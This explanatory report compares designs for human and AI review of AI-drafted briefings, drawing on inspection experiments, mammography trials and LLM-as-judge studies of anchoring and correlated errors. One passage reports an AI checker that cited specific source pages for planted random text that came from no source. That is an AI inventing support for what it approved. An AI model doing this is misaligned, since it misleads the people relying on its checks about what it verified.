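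The most positive reviewer opened 53% of discussions when the researchers asked that reviewer to start, and 9% when they asked the most negative reviewer instead. The conference accepted 21% of papers in the first group and 25% in the second. This difference could be due to chance, and herding would have produced the opposite one. At the upper end of the 95% confidence interval, asking the most positive reviewer to start raises the acceptance rate by only about one percentage point. Many reviewers ignored the request, so the effect of actually opening a discussion could be somewhat larger.

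Earlier studies had found that the first person to propose a solution tends to sway a group, but in some of them the first speakers had chosen to go first. Such people may be more assertive and might have swayed the group even if they had spoken later. The ICML reviewers had also submitted written verdicts before the discussion began. The trial therefore suggests that a department need not worry much about who speaks first if every reviewer has already filed a verdict, but it doesn't show that the same is true when nobody has.

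ICML reviewers' scores moved closer together during the discussions, by about the same amount in both groups, while the average score hardly changed. The trial had no independent measure of a paper's quality, so it can't show whether the extra agreement improved the decisions.

### What a random order can and can't do

Suppose the department tosses a coin to decide whether the analyst or the lawyer reviews each briefing first, and the second reviewer sees the first verdict. Each of them then goes second about half the time, so any bias from seeing the first verdict no longer falls mainly on legal errors or mainly on factual ones.

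The coin toss also lets the department measure the bias. Suppose the lawyer objects to 8% of briefings when going first and 5% when going second. With enough briefings, differences between them are unlikely to explain the gap. The lawyer must receive every briefing uncorrected, even if the analyst has objected to it, because corrections would leave fewer errors to find when the lawyer goes second. The department would need about 1,000 briefings in each order to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of this size, which could take years.

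Taylor-Phillips and colleagues used the reversed batches from the screening trial in a similar way in their 2024 analysis. Recall rates fell during a session for readers working in either direction, so the change came from the readers rather than from more suspicious-looking cases at the start of a batch.

A random order of review doesn't remove the bias from any particular case. If the lawyer reviews the housing briefing second and defers to the analyst's approval, the false citation still reaches the department head. The department would need blind review to protect every briefing.

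## Does giving each reviewer a different job help?

Blind review protects the lawyer's judgement by hiding the analyst's approval. This might be unnecessary if the analyst checked only the figures and the lawyer checked only the legal claims. The analyst's initials would then be no evidence that the legal claims are sound, so the lawyer would have no verdict to defer to. Dividing the work should also discourage loafing, because nobody duplicates a colleague's work and everyone can tell who should have caught a missed error.

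In several experiments, teams whose reviewers had different jobs found more errors than other teams, but some replications showed no gain. Much of the gain seems to have come from giving each reviewer an active task rather than from making the tasks different.

### Questions that require using the document

Parnas and Weiss (1985) described in *Active Design Reviews* how they divided reviewing duties at the US Naval Research Laboratory, which was redeveloping the flight software for the Navy's A-7E aircraft. They complained that in conventional reviews everyone may try to look at everything, so no one examines any part of the design closely. A reviewer who is unsure what to do can also avoid embarrassment by saying nothing.

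Parnas and Weiss replaced the single large review with several narrow ones. For the software that communicates with the aircraft's devices, the designers listed their assumptions about each device. An expert on the device checked whether those assumptions would hold for any likely replacement. A programmer with experience of such devices checked whether the list contained everything other programmers would need, and whether the functions in the design were adequate. An avionics programmer checked that the assumptions and the functions were consistent. Parnas and Weiss thought it might even help if this programmer knew little about the device.

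Parnas and Weiss required each reviewer to answer written questions, such as "Which assumptions tell you that this function can be implemented as described?" They avoided asking whether such an assumption existed, because a reviewer could say yes without reading anything. The department could likewise ask the analyst which page of each cited study supports the claim, instead of asking whether the citations are correct.

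Parnas and Weiss say that they found many more errors this way than a conventional review would have, but they give no counts. Their method also makes two changes at once, giving reviewers different duties and requiring each to use the document to answer questions. A department could adopt the second change alone by asking every reviewer the same demanding questions.

Reviewers can also divide the work in sequence. In their 1995 review, Porter and colleagues describe phased inspections, in which reviewers look for one class of defect per round and the document's author repairs what they find before the next round begins. They contrast this with N-fold inspection, in which several teams separately search the whole document for every class of defect.

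### Three specialists or three generalists?

Suppose a briefing can contain wrong figures, wrong statements of law and bad citations, and that reviewers' misses are independent. Three generalists look for all three kinds of error, and each finds 50% of every kind. Together they miss 12.5% of the errors (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5) and find 87.5%. Three specialists take one kind each, and each finds 85% of their own kind but only 10% of the others. Together they miss 12.15% (0.15 × 0.9 × 0.9) and find about 88%.

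The two teams do almost equally well because each specialist is thorough enough to make up for how little their colleagues notice. But if the briefing also contains a kind of error nobody thought to assign, such as a proposal the minister has already rejected, the generalists still find 87.5% of these errors, while the specialists find only 27%.

The comparison changes if generalists tend to miss the same errors. Suppose half the errors of every kind are easy and half are hard. Each generalist finds 80% of the easy ones and 20% of the hard ones. Each specialist finds 95% and 75% of their own kind, and 18% and 2% of the others. The individual averages are the same as before, but the team results are not:

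| Team | Assigned kinds found | Unassigned kind found |
|---|---|---|
| Generalists, errors equally hard | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| Specialists, errors equally hard | 87.9% | 27.1% |
| Generalists, some errors harder | 74.0% | 74.0% |
| Specialists, some errors harder | 86.3% | 25.4% |

When some errors are harder to find than others, the generalists do worse because they rely on each other to catch what they miss. The specialists are hardly affected on their assigned kinds of error, since each kind depends mostly on one person. The generalists find more errors overall once unassigned kinds make up about 0.6% of errors if all errors are equally hard, or about 20% if some are harder.

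### Experiments with separate search tasks

Adam Porter, Lawrence Votta and Victor Basili tested whether it helps to give each reviewer a different job, using 48 graduate students. Porter and Votta then repeated the experiment with 18 professional developers at Lucent Technologies, as reported in *Comparing Detection Methods For Software Requirements Inspections*. Teams of three inspected two documents that set out what a program must do, one for a water-level monitor (42 known faults) and one for a car's cruise control (26 known faults).

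Some teams worked ad hoc, with only a list of fault types to guide them. In others, all three members used the same checklist. In the remaining teams, each member followed a different procedure, called a scenario, for finding one class of fault: inconsistent data types, incorrect functions, or missing and ambiguous functions. Everyone searched alone for up to two hours before the team met to compile its list. The teams found these shares of the known faults:

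| Document and reviewers | Ad hoc | Checklist | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water level, students | 43% | 41% | 57% |
| Water level, professionals | 24% | 17% | 43% |
| Cruise control, students | 31% | 24% | 45% |
| Cruise control, professionals | 27% | 15% | 33% |

Student teams using scenarios found 51% of the faults, compared with 35% for other student teams. Among professionals, the figures were 38% and 21%, but these are less certain because each came from only two teams. Practice might also have helped the teams using scenarios, since 11 of the 15 inspections with scenarios were the team's second, but teams in general did not do significantly better in the second round.

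More than half of the faults fell outside all three scenarios. Regnell, Runeson and Thelin (2000), in *Are the Perspectives Really Different?*, report that the students who used scenarios found more of the targeted faults than their classmates did, and about as many of the others. Having a special duty apparently didn't stop them from noticing other problems, which is a better result than the specialist example above would predict. If the department's specialists each found 85% of the errors assigned to them and 50% of all others, the team would catch 96% of assigned errors and 87.5% of unassigned ones.

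Other experiments with the same documents found less benefit from scenarios. Lanubile and Visaggio (1997), in *A Replicated Experiment to Assess Requirements Inspection Techniques*, repeated the experiment in Bari with materials from the original investigators. According to Regnell and colleagues, the 30 students there did no better with scenarios, even at finding the faults the scenarios targeted. An experiment with 24 students in Linköping found no advantage over a checklist, and one with 50 students at Strathclyde found an advantage only for the cruise-control document.

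Regnell and colleagues describe a 1999 analysis by Hayes, who combined these five experiments and found that their results were too different to reflect a single effect. Hayes suggested that the results differed because the American participants knew the notation better and were more used to cars with cruise control. The explanation about cruise control fits poorly with the Strathclyde result, since scenarios helped there only on the cruise control topic. Another difference is that Porter and Votta, who had helped develop the scenarios, ran both experiments that showed clear gains.

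### Reading as a designer, a tester or a user

Reviewers can also divide the work according to who will use the document. In *The Empirical Investigation of Perspective-Based Reading*, Basili, Green and colleagues asked NASA software developers to read requirements as a designer, a tester or a user. The designer drafted a design, the tester wrote tests and the user wrote a manual, and each answered questions about the requirements as they worked.

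Twelve developers took part in a 1994 pilot and 14 others in a second run in 1995. They first used their usual method to review two documents, one on a general subject and one on NASA flight software. Two days later, they reviewed two more, with each developer reading from a single assigned perspective. They worked alone, and the researchers later combined their lists to simulate every possible team of three. The teams that used assigned perspectives had one reader for each perspective.

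| Run and documents | Usual method | Three perspectives |
|---|---|---|
| 1994, general | 44.3% | 52.9% |
| 1994, NASA | 30.1% | 31.3% |
| 1995, general | 48.2% | 62.4% |
| 1995, NASA | 79.3% | 85.3% |

Both gains were statistically significant at the 5% level in 1995, but neither was in 1994. Everyone used the usual method first, so practice could explain part of the improvement. Basili and colleagues had no group that used the usual method on both days, partly because they wanted every volunteer to benefit from the training.

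Individual readers improved too. On the general documents in 1995, they found an average of 25% of the defects with the usual method and 32% with a perspective. If their misses had been independent, teams of three such readers would have missed 43% with the usual method and 31% with perspectives. The simulated teams missed 52% and 38%, about a fifth more in both cases. Perspectives therefore don't seem to have made the readers' misses overlap less, and the teams did better mainly because their members did. On the NASA documents that year, teams using the usual method missed about 41% more defects than independent readers would have, while teams using perspectives missed about 27% more, so giving readers different perspectives may itself have helped there.

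Regnell and colleagues tested whether readers with different perspectives find different defects. They assigned 30 students at Lund University to the same three perspectives, ten to each. Five of each ten read a document about a cash machine, and the other five read one about a parking garage. The three groups did not differ significantly in how many defects they found, how fast they found them or which ones they found. The students found 48 different defects in total, of which 20 were found by readers from all three perspectives and only 8 by readers from just one.

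Regnell and colleagues also list how many readers from each perspective found each defect, and by those counts, mixing perspectives would add almost nothing. A team of three with one reader from each perspective would find an average of 51% of the cash-machine defects, compared with 50% for three readers who shared a perspective. For the parking garage, both kinds of team would average 48%.

The experiment could have missed a modest benefit because it had only five readers per perspective for each document. Regnell and colleagues concluded from a simulation that 30 participants were enough to reveal fairly small differences, but the simulation gave each perspective ten readers for the same document.

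*What do we know about perspective-based reading?* (Ciolkowski, 2009) combined the available experiments on teams and found no clear benefit from giving reviewers different perspectives. On requirements documents, teams using perspectives did better than teams with no set method but worse than teams using checklists. This would make sense if reviewers mainly benefit from a structured task, which a shared checklist also gives them. But in Porter and Votta's experiments, checklists were no better than working ad hoc. Ciolkowski also found strong signs of researcher bias, so the reported gains may be overstated.

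Whether perspectives do better than a checklist can also vary between documents. *Data Analysis of the First Two PBR Replications in Readers Project* (Fabbri, Maldonado and colleagues, 2004) reports two experiments with Brazilian undergraduates. Perspectives did better on one document in both experiments, but the checklist did better on the other document in the first experiment.

These results don't show that a lawyer and an analyst would find the same errors. At NASA in 1995, the researchers assigned perspectives at random, and at Lund they spread experienced students evenly among the perspectives. Telling a programmer to read as a tester doesn't give them a tester's knowledge, whereas the department's lawyer already knows things the analyst doesn't. Parnas and Weiss chose reviewers for their expertise, but dividing the work that way remains largely untested.

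Experienced reviewers may also ignore an assigned method. One of the NASA developers said, "I reverted to what I normally do." Regnell and colleagues describe a later experiment with 66 students in Maryland, in which perspectives helped those with little or moderate experience but not those with the most. The students who used perspectives also found fewer defects per hour, so the extra defects they found took more time.

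### What falls between the duties

Some errors are visible only to someone who compares sections. Suppose the costs in the housing briefing are based on the new subsidy starting in April, but under the law described in the legal section it can't start before July. The arithmetic and the law are both right, so the analyst and the lawyer can both do their jobs properly and approve. Someone needs the job of comparing the two sections, as the avionics programmer compared assumptions with functions. Parnas and Weiss made such comparisons easier by having designers write their assumptions down in one place. The department could likewise ask the authors to list every date and legal condition that the costs depend on.

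A meeting of the specialists afterwards may not be enough. In Porter and Votta's experiment with professionals, team meetings found another 5% of the faults on average but dropped about 7% that a member had already found. The students' meetings also lost more faults than they gained. Members may have persuaded each other that a real fault was harmless, or been unable to remember why they had objected. When each reviewer has a different job, a colleague who hasn't studied the legal section can't easily defend a legal objection that the lawyer starts to doubt.

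Dividing duties among reviewers also works only as well as the list of error types it is based on. Porter and Votta based their scenarios on questions from several industrial checklists, yet the scenarios didn't cover most of the faults. A department that builds its list from past mistakes will leave out any kind of error it has never caught. If nobody there has seen a citation to a nonexistent study, the analyst may be assigned to check that citations are up to date but not that the cited studies exist.

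A team of specialists also has less protection against one person's failure. If the citation specialist approves without reading, the team's detection rate for bad citations falls from 88% to 19% in the first version of the example. If one of the three generalists does the same, their team's rate falls only to 75%.

The cover sheet should therefore state what each person checked. Otherwise a department head who sees two sets of initials may assume that two people checked the citations when only one did. Later corrections can also invalidate an earlier check. If the lawyer rewrites a paragraph after the analyst has approved the figures, the new version may contain a wrong figure that no remaining reviewer is assigned to check.

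Dividing the work also makes it harder to estimate how many errors remain. Capture-recapture relies on the overlap between reviewers' lists, and Regnell and colleagues point out that perspective-based reading aims to reduce that overlap. Suppose a set of briefings contains 300 errors, 100 of each of the three kinds. Two specialists with the detection rates in the first example would find 105 errors each, with only 18 on both lists. The Lincoln-Petersen formula would estimate about 612 errors, roughly twice the true number. Two independent generalists would find 150 each, with 75 in common, and the formula would give the correct total of 300.

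### Leaving some overlap

Parnas and Weiss expected their questions to miss some problems, so they also asked a few people to review the design as a whole. The department could likewise add a general reviewer, or keep three reviewers and have each spend half their time on their own duty and half reading for anything wrong. The table below compares these arrangements when some errors are harder to find than others. For the reviewers who split their time, it assumes that they find a constant share of the remaining errors in each extra minute of the same kind of reading.

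| Team | Assigned kinds found | Unassigned kind found |
|---|---|---|
| Three generalists | 74% | 74% |
| Three specialists | 86% | 25% |
| Three reviewers who split their time | 82% | 62% |
| Three specialists and a generalist | 90% | 57% |
| Four generalists | 79% | 79% |

When reviewers split their time, their detection rate for assigned errors is about 5 percentage points lower than under full specialisation, but their rate for unassigned errors more than doubles. At these rates, splitting time is the best arrangement for three people if between about 11% and 39% of errors fall outside the assigned kinds. Full specialisation finds more errors below that range, and three generalists find more above it. The department won't know the share in advance, but it can record which errors no one was assigned to find and add the common ones to the list.

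A smaller overlap would still restore the estimate of remaining errors. The analyst and the lawyer could both search the same few randomly chosen sections for every kind of error and divide the duties elsewhere. Capture-recapture would then work about as well in those sections as it does for any two generalists, although it would still tend to underestimate the number of errors that are hard to find.

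Where duties overlap, however, one reviewer's approval again covers part of another's work, so the department would still need to hide verdicts on the shared parts until both reviewers have recorded them.

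## What changes when an AI writes the draft or does the first check?

In the housing example, an AI system wrote the draft and people checked it. The department could also have an AI check the draft before the analyst opens it, or replace some of the officials with AI models. People may trust an AI's opinion more or less than a colleague's, so the findings about human reviewers may not apply when the opinion comes from an AI. AI reviewers may also make the same mistakes, even when none sees another's verdict.

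Mistakes that two AIs share seem harder to fix than one AI's deference to the other. In one test, a second AI was less likely to repeat the first AI's errors when it couldn't see the first AI's verdict, but it still repeated two thirds of them.

### Radiologists who read after an AI

Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, asked four radiologists to act as second readers of mammograms from 220 women, 85 of whom had breast cancer. The first reader was either a commercial AI system or one of five other radiologists. The researchers chose at random which kind of first reader each case would have, and whether to tell the second reader which it was. Second readers, whose decision was final, always saw the first reader's marks as plain boxes and could accept them, dismiss them or add their own.

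| | AI first | Radiologist first |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers the first reader detected | 83.6% | 84.3% |
| Healthy breasts the first reader cleared | 71.5% | 84.5% |
| Cancers detected in the final decision | 85.2% | 90.7% |
| Healthy breasts cleared in the final decision | 79.5% | 83.6% |
| Final decisions that were correct | 80.8% | 85.0% |

Final decisions were less accurate when the AI read first than when a radiologist did, mainly because the AI raised many more false alarms and the second readers removed only some of them. Second readers also added less to cancer detection after the AI. In 13 readings they dismissed a cancer that the AI had marked correctly, but they never dismissed one that a radiologist had marked. Without those dismissals, the final detection rate after the AI would have been about 92%, slightly higher than after a radiologist.

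Yet second readers seemed better at correcting the AI's errors than a colleague's. In a model that accounts for whether the first reader was right, the odds of a correct final decision were 2.14 times as high when the AI read first than when a radiologist did (95% confidence interval 1.45 to 3.15). For example, if second readers corrected 40% of a radiologist's errors, they would correct about 59% of the AI's.

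Sossavi and colleagues attribute this to greater scrutiny of the AI, but its errors may have been easier to spot. Second readers dismissed 63% of its false marks on large, harmless calcium deposits, but only 21% of those on benign masses. The estimate also includes cases in which second readers didn't know who had gone first, so distrust of the AI can't explain those corrections unless the readers guessed.

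The correction rate rose from 13.6% to 19.1% when second readers were told who had done the first reading. These percentages seem to be shares of a total that includes readings with no error to correct, not shares of the first readers' errors, because they and the reported test statistic fit 60 and 84 corrections out of 440 readings each. According to the paper's table of outcomes, second readers corrected 213 of 446 first-reader errors (48%) and overturned 68 correct opinions. The 48% is approximate, because the table implies that the two readers agreed on 84% of readings, while the text gives 87%.

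The benefit of disclosure doesn't depend on that denominator. In the model that accounts for whether the first reader was right, disclosure raised the odds of a correct final decision by 58%. This may be because second readers had received a one-page summary of the AI's performance and common failures, which they could use only if they knew the marks came from the AI.

The experiment can't measure anchoring, because no group of second readers worked blind. Second readers missed 32 of the 52 cancers that the first reader had missed (62%), but only 13 of the 316 that the first reader had marked (4%). The absence of a mark may have reassured them, or those cancers may have been hard for anyone to see. As with the easy and hard errors in the earlier example, the overlap alone doesn't show which.

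The results may also not apply to ordinary screening. More than a third of the women had cancer, which may have made the radiologists more alert. At a realistic cancer rate of 0.6%, the researchers estimate that a screening programme would recall 20.8% of women after an AI first reading and 16.8% after a human one. The English programme recalls about 4%. At least one author is affiliated with Hera-MI, which makes the AI.

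### When radiologists follow a wrong suggestion

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues (2023) that found far more deference. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms after seeing a suggested category that they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to make the system credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

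| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings after a correct suggestion | Correct ratings after a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Correct suggestions presumably helped the radiologists, so these gaps overstate the harm of a wrong suggestion compared with no suggestion. But when the suggestion was wrong, even the most experienced radiologists gave the wrong rating more than half the time.

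Dratsch and colleagues introduced the AI differently from Sossavi and colleagues, which might explain much of the contrast in their results. Dratsch and colleagues first showed radiologists a run of correct suggestions, while Sossavi and colleagues told theirs how the AI tended to fail, and its many false alarms regularly reminded them. This fits the results of Conte and Jacobs and the robot inspector experiment, in which people seemed to miss more errors after a highly reliable predecessor. A good AI reviewer may therefore leave fewer errors for the analyst to find, but also make the analyst more likely to miss those that remain.

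### Editing a draft

An AI's draft already proposes what to say, though it gives the person editing it no earlier verdict to copy. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* reports a Dutch-language trial in which 100 clinicians sent 919 messages and could start each from an AI's draft or a blank page. They used the draft for 58% of messages and kept more than a tenth of its wording in 43% of those, or about a quarter of all messages. In one example, the draft suggested sending a stool sample three weeks after a norovirus infection, and the clinician rewrote the reply to advise waiting four.

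*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial, also found little sign that physicians copied an AI's assessment wholesale. A statistical classifier could barely distinguish the notes of physicians who had received the assessment from those of physicians who hadn't. This is weak evidence that the physicians would have caught a mistake, because their notes would also look alike if the AI usually reached the same conclusions as they did. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites another randomised study in which physicians tended to follow a language model even when it was wrong.

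Review can remove most errors when the reviewer already knows what the text should contain. *For the record*, a review of research on automated clinical notes, reports that human checking cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. A doctor who dictated a note can remember what they said, but the analyst checking an AI-written briefing has to look up each study. Omissions may be especially hard to find in either kind of draft because the reviewer has to notice what is missing.

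### AI reviewers that see an earlier verdict

*Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) tested whether one AI model repeats another's mistakes when it can see them. People had classified business messages as compliant, "drifting" or prohibited, and an older model had misclassified 222 of them. The researchers had GPT-4.1 classify those 222 again, with or without the older model's label.

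| What GPT-4.1 did with the first model's errors | First label hidden | First label visible |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected the error | 21.6% | 11.3% |
| Repeated the error | 65.8% | 81.5% |
| Made a different error | 12.6% | 7.2% |

Hiding the label nearly doubled the share of errors that GPT-4.1 corrected. Even then, GPT-4.1 gave the same wrong answer as the first model in about two thirds of cases. Blind review removed the influence of the first verdict, but much more of the overlap came from the models' own tendency to make the same errors.

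The researchers also took 219 messages that the first model had classified correctly and showed GPT-4.1 a randomly chosen wrong label for each. Its accuracy fell from 76.3% to 68.5%. It switched to the wrong label on 17 of the 167 messages it had classified correctly without seeing a label. When the prompt warned it to disregard earlier verdicts, its accuracy was 74.4% whether or not it saw the label. The same kind of warning didn't help in a test with numerical scores, so a department would be safer removing the verdict than telling the AI to ignore it.

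In their main experiment, Kapetanovic and colleagues had eight models score 20 texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. Some prompts called the text a revision and gave an earlier score, which the researchers had picked at random from below the pass mark. With these prompts, seven of the eight models gave lower scores on average. The pass rate fell by 22 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and by 14 points for GPT-4.1, but showed no clear change for two Llama models. The effect was weakest for code review. Since every earlier score was a fail, this experiment shows how AI reviewers respond to a visible objection.

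In *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested visible approvals by asking eight models whether pieces of code contained a security flaw, sometimes adding that an automated analysis had marked the code "SAFE". The label reduced the share of flawed pieces that Qwen3 Coder flagged by 18 percentage points, and the share that Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged by 12 points. GPT 5.2 was unaffected, and Mistral Small 3 flagged slightly more. A weaker statement, that the code had passed its pre-merge checks, reduced the shares for Qwen and Claude by only 5 and 2 points.

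False alarms and correct detections rose and fell almost exactly together. In signal detection terms, the labels changed the models' threshold for objecting but not their sensitivity, which was already low. Half of the C and C++ samples were flawed, and only about 49% to 55% of the samples the models flagged were flawed, close to what guessing would give. The experiment therefore can't show how many real flaws a competent reviewer would miss because of a visible approval.

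A correct earlier verdict can also help an AI reviewer. Preiss and Yang (2026), in *Guiding LLM Peer Reviewers*, gave models the score that human experts had assigned to a piece of research. The models' own scores became more accurate, and they didn't simply copy the experts' score. The evidence in their written reviews also changed, so a detailed explanation from an AI reviewer doesn't prove that it reached its verdict independently. The models were also less reliable at covering the weaknesses experts had noted than the strengths, which is a serious limitation in a reviewer whose job is to find faults.

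Some AI reviewers invent support for what they approve. In *Expediting data extraction using a large language model (LLM)* (2025), researchers planted errors in a completed table of facts from ten sources and asked a language model to check it. The model caught one of ten wrong publication dates and one of four passages of random text. It missed all seven wrong entries for a study's objective and all 40 entries that the researchers had swapped between columns or rows. It also cited specific pages for two of the random passages, although neither came from the source. Parnas and Weiss might have suggested asking a reviewer which page supports each claim, but with an AI this works only if someone checks the cited pages.

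### How often AI reviewers make the same mistakes

Kohli had nine models from seven developers judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, counted an answer as wrong if it differed from the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, on a scale where 0 means no association and 1 means that they always err on the same items. A standard formula converts this into a number of independent votes:

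effective votes = number of reviewers ÷ (1 + (number of reviewers − 1) × average correlation)

For the nine models, this gives 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 independent votes. At the same correlation, even an unlimited number of models would be worth only 2.6. The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best member alone.

Agreement among the models was also much weaker evidence of correctness than it seemed. All nine gave the same answer to 319 of the 1,000 questions, and 9.1% of those answers were wrong. If the models had erred independently, only about 0.02% would have been wrong.

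Some of the "errors" may be reasonable readings, because Kohli deliberately included many questions on which people disagree. This probably isn't the main explanation, since the nine models were still worth only 2.7 votes on questions where at least 80% of people agreed. They were worth 2.0 in a different test, in which they chose the better of two answers and the majority was right 93% of the time.

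Choosing models from different developers helped little. The average correlation was about 0.44 for models from the same developer and 0.39 for models from different ones, and the three most similar pairs all came from different developers. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike.

Human disagreement about the questions explained only about 7% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent voters would have achieved. This is consistent with the earlier formula for shared difficulty. The formula depends on what the reviewers themselves find hard, and a question that is easy for people can be hard for every model.

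Other research also finds that models share errors, though the amount of overlap varies with the task. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found more overlap between models from the same developer and between more accurate models. The tests described here used models from early 2026 or before. Newer models may make fewer mistakes, but the finding about accuracy suggests that their remaining mistakes could overlap more.

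In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), three AI judges assessed 84 items on which another model had been confidently wrong. They repeated its error in 218 of 252 verdicts, where 121 were expected. The study suggests this was partly because the written criteria pointed clearly to one answer while the official label gave another, so some of the shared errors may be faults in the labels.

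*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three models, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. The comparison is rough because the human figures come from earlier studies, and because an unexpected event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction.

### What several AI approvals are worth

Suppose the department uses AI reviewers that each miss 20% of errors, and one objection is enough to stop a briefing. If their misses had the correlation of 0.39 that Kohli measured, two of them would both miss 10.2% of errors (0.2² + 0.39 × 0.2 × 0.8), compared with 4% for independent reviewers and 6.25% in the earlier example with easy and hard errors. For more than two reviewers, the result depends on how difficulty varies between errors. The table assumes difficulty follows a beta distribution, a common choice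 for proportions.

| AI reviewers | Errors that all miss if independent | Errors that all miss if correlated |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 10.2% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 6.6% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 3.7% |
| 9 | 0.00005% | 1.9% |

Five of these AI reviewers would catch about as many errors as two independent ones. Nobody has measured this correlation for AI models checking government briefings, so the table shows how much shared errors could matter but doesn't predict how many there will be.

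Shared errors also make each additional approval less reassuring. In the earlier example, two independent approvals lowered the risk that a briefing contained a serious error from 20% to 1.1%. Approvals from two correlated AI reviewers would lower it only to about 2.7%, assuming that their false objections are equally correlated. This is close to the 3.1% for a lawyer who copies the analyst half the time, even though neither AI has seen the other's verdict.

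Extra AI reviewers can be useful in an approval chain where one objection is enough to stop the briefing, even though the panel in Kohli's experiment did no better than its best member. Kohli tested majority voting, in which eight models that miss an error can outvote the one that detects it.

### Where reviewers find different errors

AI models' results seem to overlap less when the models search a long document than when they choose between fixed answers. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) describes a test with 100 errors planted in ten psychology papers. The errors that different models caught were "surprisingly uncorrelated", so pooling their lists was a good strategy. The correlation may be low because a model reviewing a whole paper reports only some of the problems it could find. If so, running the same model twice might also help. The test didn't count false objections, and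 a pooled list could contain many of them.

Whether a second model adds anything also depends on the knowledge available to it. In *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026), an AI reviewer found all five textbook programming bugs in every run. Other bugs, such as a tax calculation that applied one flat rate instead of a rate for each bracket, were errors only by the conventions of a particular field. AI reviewers' detection rates for these bugs ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the model family and how obscure the convention was. If a department has an unwritten rule about which costs a briefing must include, several AI reviewers could all miss a violation because none of them had access to the rule.

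Tanveer (2026), in *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, varied the reviewer's ability. One model answered 100 problems, another reviewed the answers, and the first could then revise them. A moderately capable reviewer from a different model family raised the share of correct answers from 52% to 64% without making any correct answer wrong. The weakest reviewer doubled the amount of text the models had to process but changed none of the final answers, so its approval would have given the department no information.

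False objections introduced errors when the model reviewed its own answers. It rejected 18 correct answers, left 15 of them unchanged and revised the other three, all of which became wrong. A human author might defend a sound paragraph against a mistaken reviewer, but an AI that accepts every objection can add errors after the other reviewers have finished.

A person and an AI may have fewer misses in common than two AIs do. In the mammogram experiment, subtle asymmetries or areas of increased density accounted for 4 of the 15 cancers that at least one radiologist missed as first reader, but none of the 8 that the AI missed. These numbers are small, but they suggest that radiologists and the AI tend to miss different kinds of cancer.

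People may lose some of that difference if they use AI to prepare their reviews. *Twice-Told Critiques* (2026) found that reviewers of the same conference paper increasingly raise the same points. The overlap rose even between reviews that a detector didn't flag as AI-written, although the detector can miss AI text and reviewers may have used AI only to find points to raise. If the analyst and the lawyer both ask the same model what is wrong with the housing briefing, both may approve the false citation because the model's answer left it out, even though neither has seen the other's verdict.

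## Which review design suits approval of AI-drafted work?

No published study seems to have compared whole approval chains for AI-drafted documents. *DOCUEVAL* (2025) describes the closest design, a document evaluation tool that requires reviewers to complete their own evaluation before they can see the AI's. The tool then shows the two side by side, with the evidence behind the AI's conclusions.

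Any recommendation for such chains is therefore an inference from other fields. There is good evidence that a visible verdict can influence the next reviewer, but weaker evidence that hiding verdicts improves the final decision. The evidence for separate duties is mixed, and the largest trial of a changed order found no benefit.

### Matching the design to the task

| Design | Fault it addresses | Fault it leaves | Cost in time | Tasks it fits |
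|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible sequence | Later reviewers don't know why the draft changed, or report faults that colleagues have already found | Later reviewers may search less or defer | Each review waits for the one before | Short, low-risk drafts, and checks that depend on an earlier result |
| Blind parallel review | An earlier verdict influences the next reviewer | Reviewers still miss the same hard errors | Reviews overlap, but settling disputes takes time | Matters of judgement, and decisions where a missed error would do great harm |
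| Changed order | Reviewers tire or lose attention at the same point | Visible verdicts still influence later reviewers | Almost none | Long documents or batches where reviewers miss more errors near the end |
| Separate duties | Everyone skims everything | Nobody looks for unassigned errors | Less reading for each person, but someone must define the duties | Long documents that need several kinds of expertise |

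A department can combine these designs. Length is the main reason to divide the work, since two people can each recheck every claim in a two-page letter but not in a 60-page assessment. Blind review is most useful where no source can settle the question, such as whether a legal risk is acceptable. Where a source exists, reviewers can resolve disagreements quickly by checking it.

The department also has to weigh the harm of a missed error against the harm of delay. In an earlier example, 5% of the briefings that the analyst approved contained a serious error. If a second reviewer catches 69% of those errors, as in the example with easy and hard errors, the second review stops a serious error in about one approved briefing in 29. If it also delays every briefing by a day, it is worthwhile only when a serious error does more harm than delaying 29 briefings by a day each. Staff time and false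 objections raise that threshold. Parallel review lowers it because both people read at once, so the extra delay comes mainly from settling their disputes.

### A chain for a 60-page assessment

Suppose an AI system has drafted a 60-page assessment of a proposed safety rule for gas boilers in rented homes. The department head must sign it but has only an hour for it. An analyst checks the figures and citations, a lawyer checks the statements of law, and a policy officer reads the whole document for contradictions and anything else that seems wrong. The analyst and the lawyer also search the same 12 randomly chosen pages for every kind of error, so their duties partly overlap. An AI checker compares each citation with its source. A coordinator runs the process but doesn't review any of the work.

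| Day | What happens | What stays hidden | Support for this step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | The coordinator freezes version 1 and gives each reviewer a copy, a written duty and a list linking each claim to its source | Other reviewers' comments and the AI checker's results | Good evidence that visible verdicts influence reviewers, but mixed evidence for separate duties |
| Wednesday | Each reviewer files a verdict, a list of errors and a record of what they checked, and the software locks all three | Every reviewer's file, until the last one arrives | Good evidence that blind review preserves disagreements, but less that it improves decisions |
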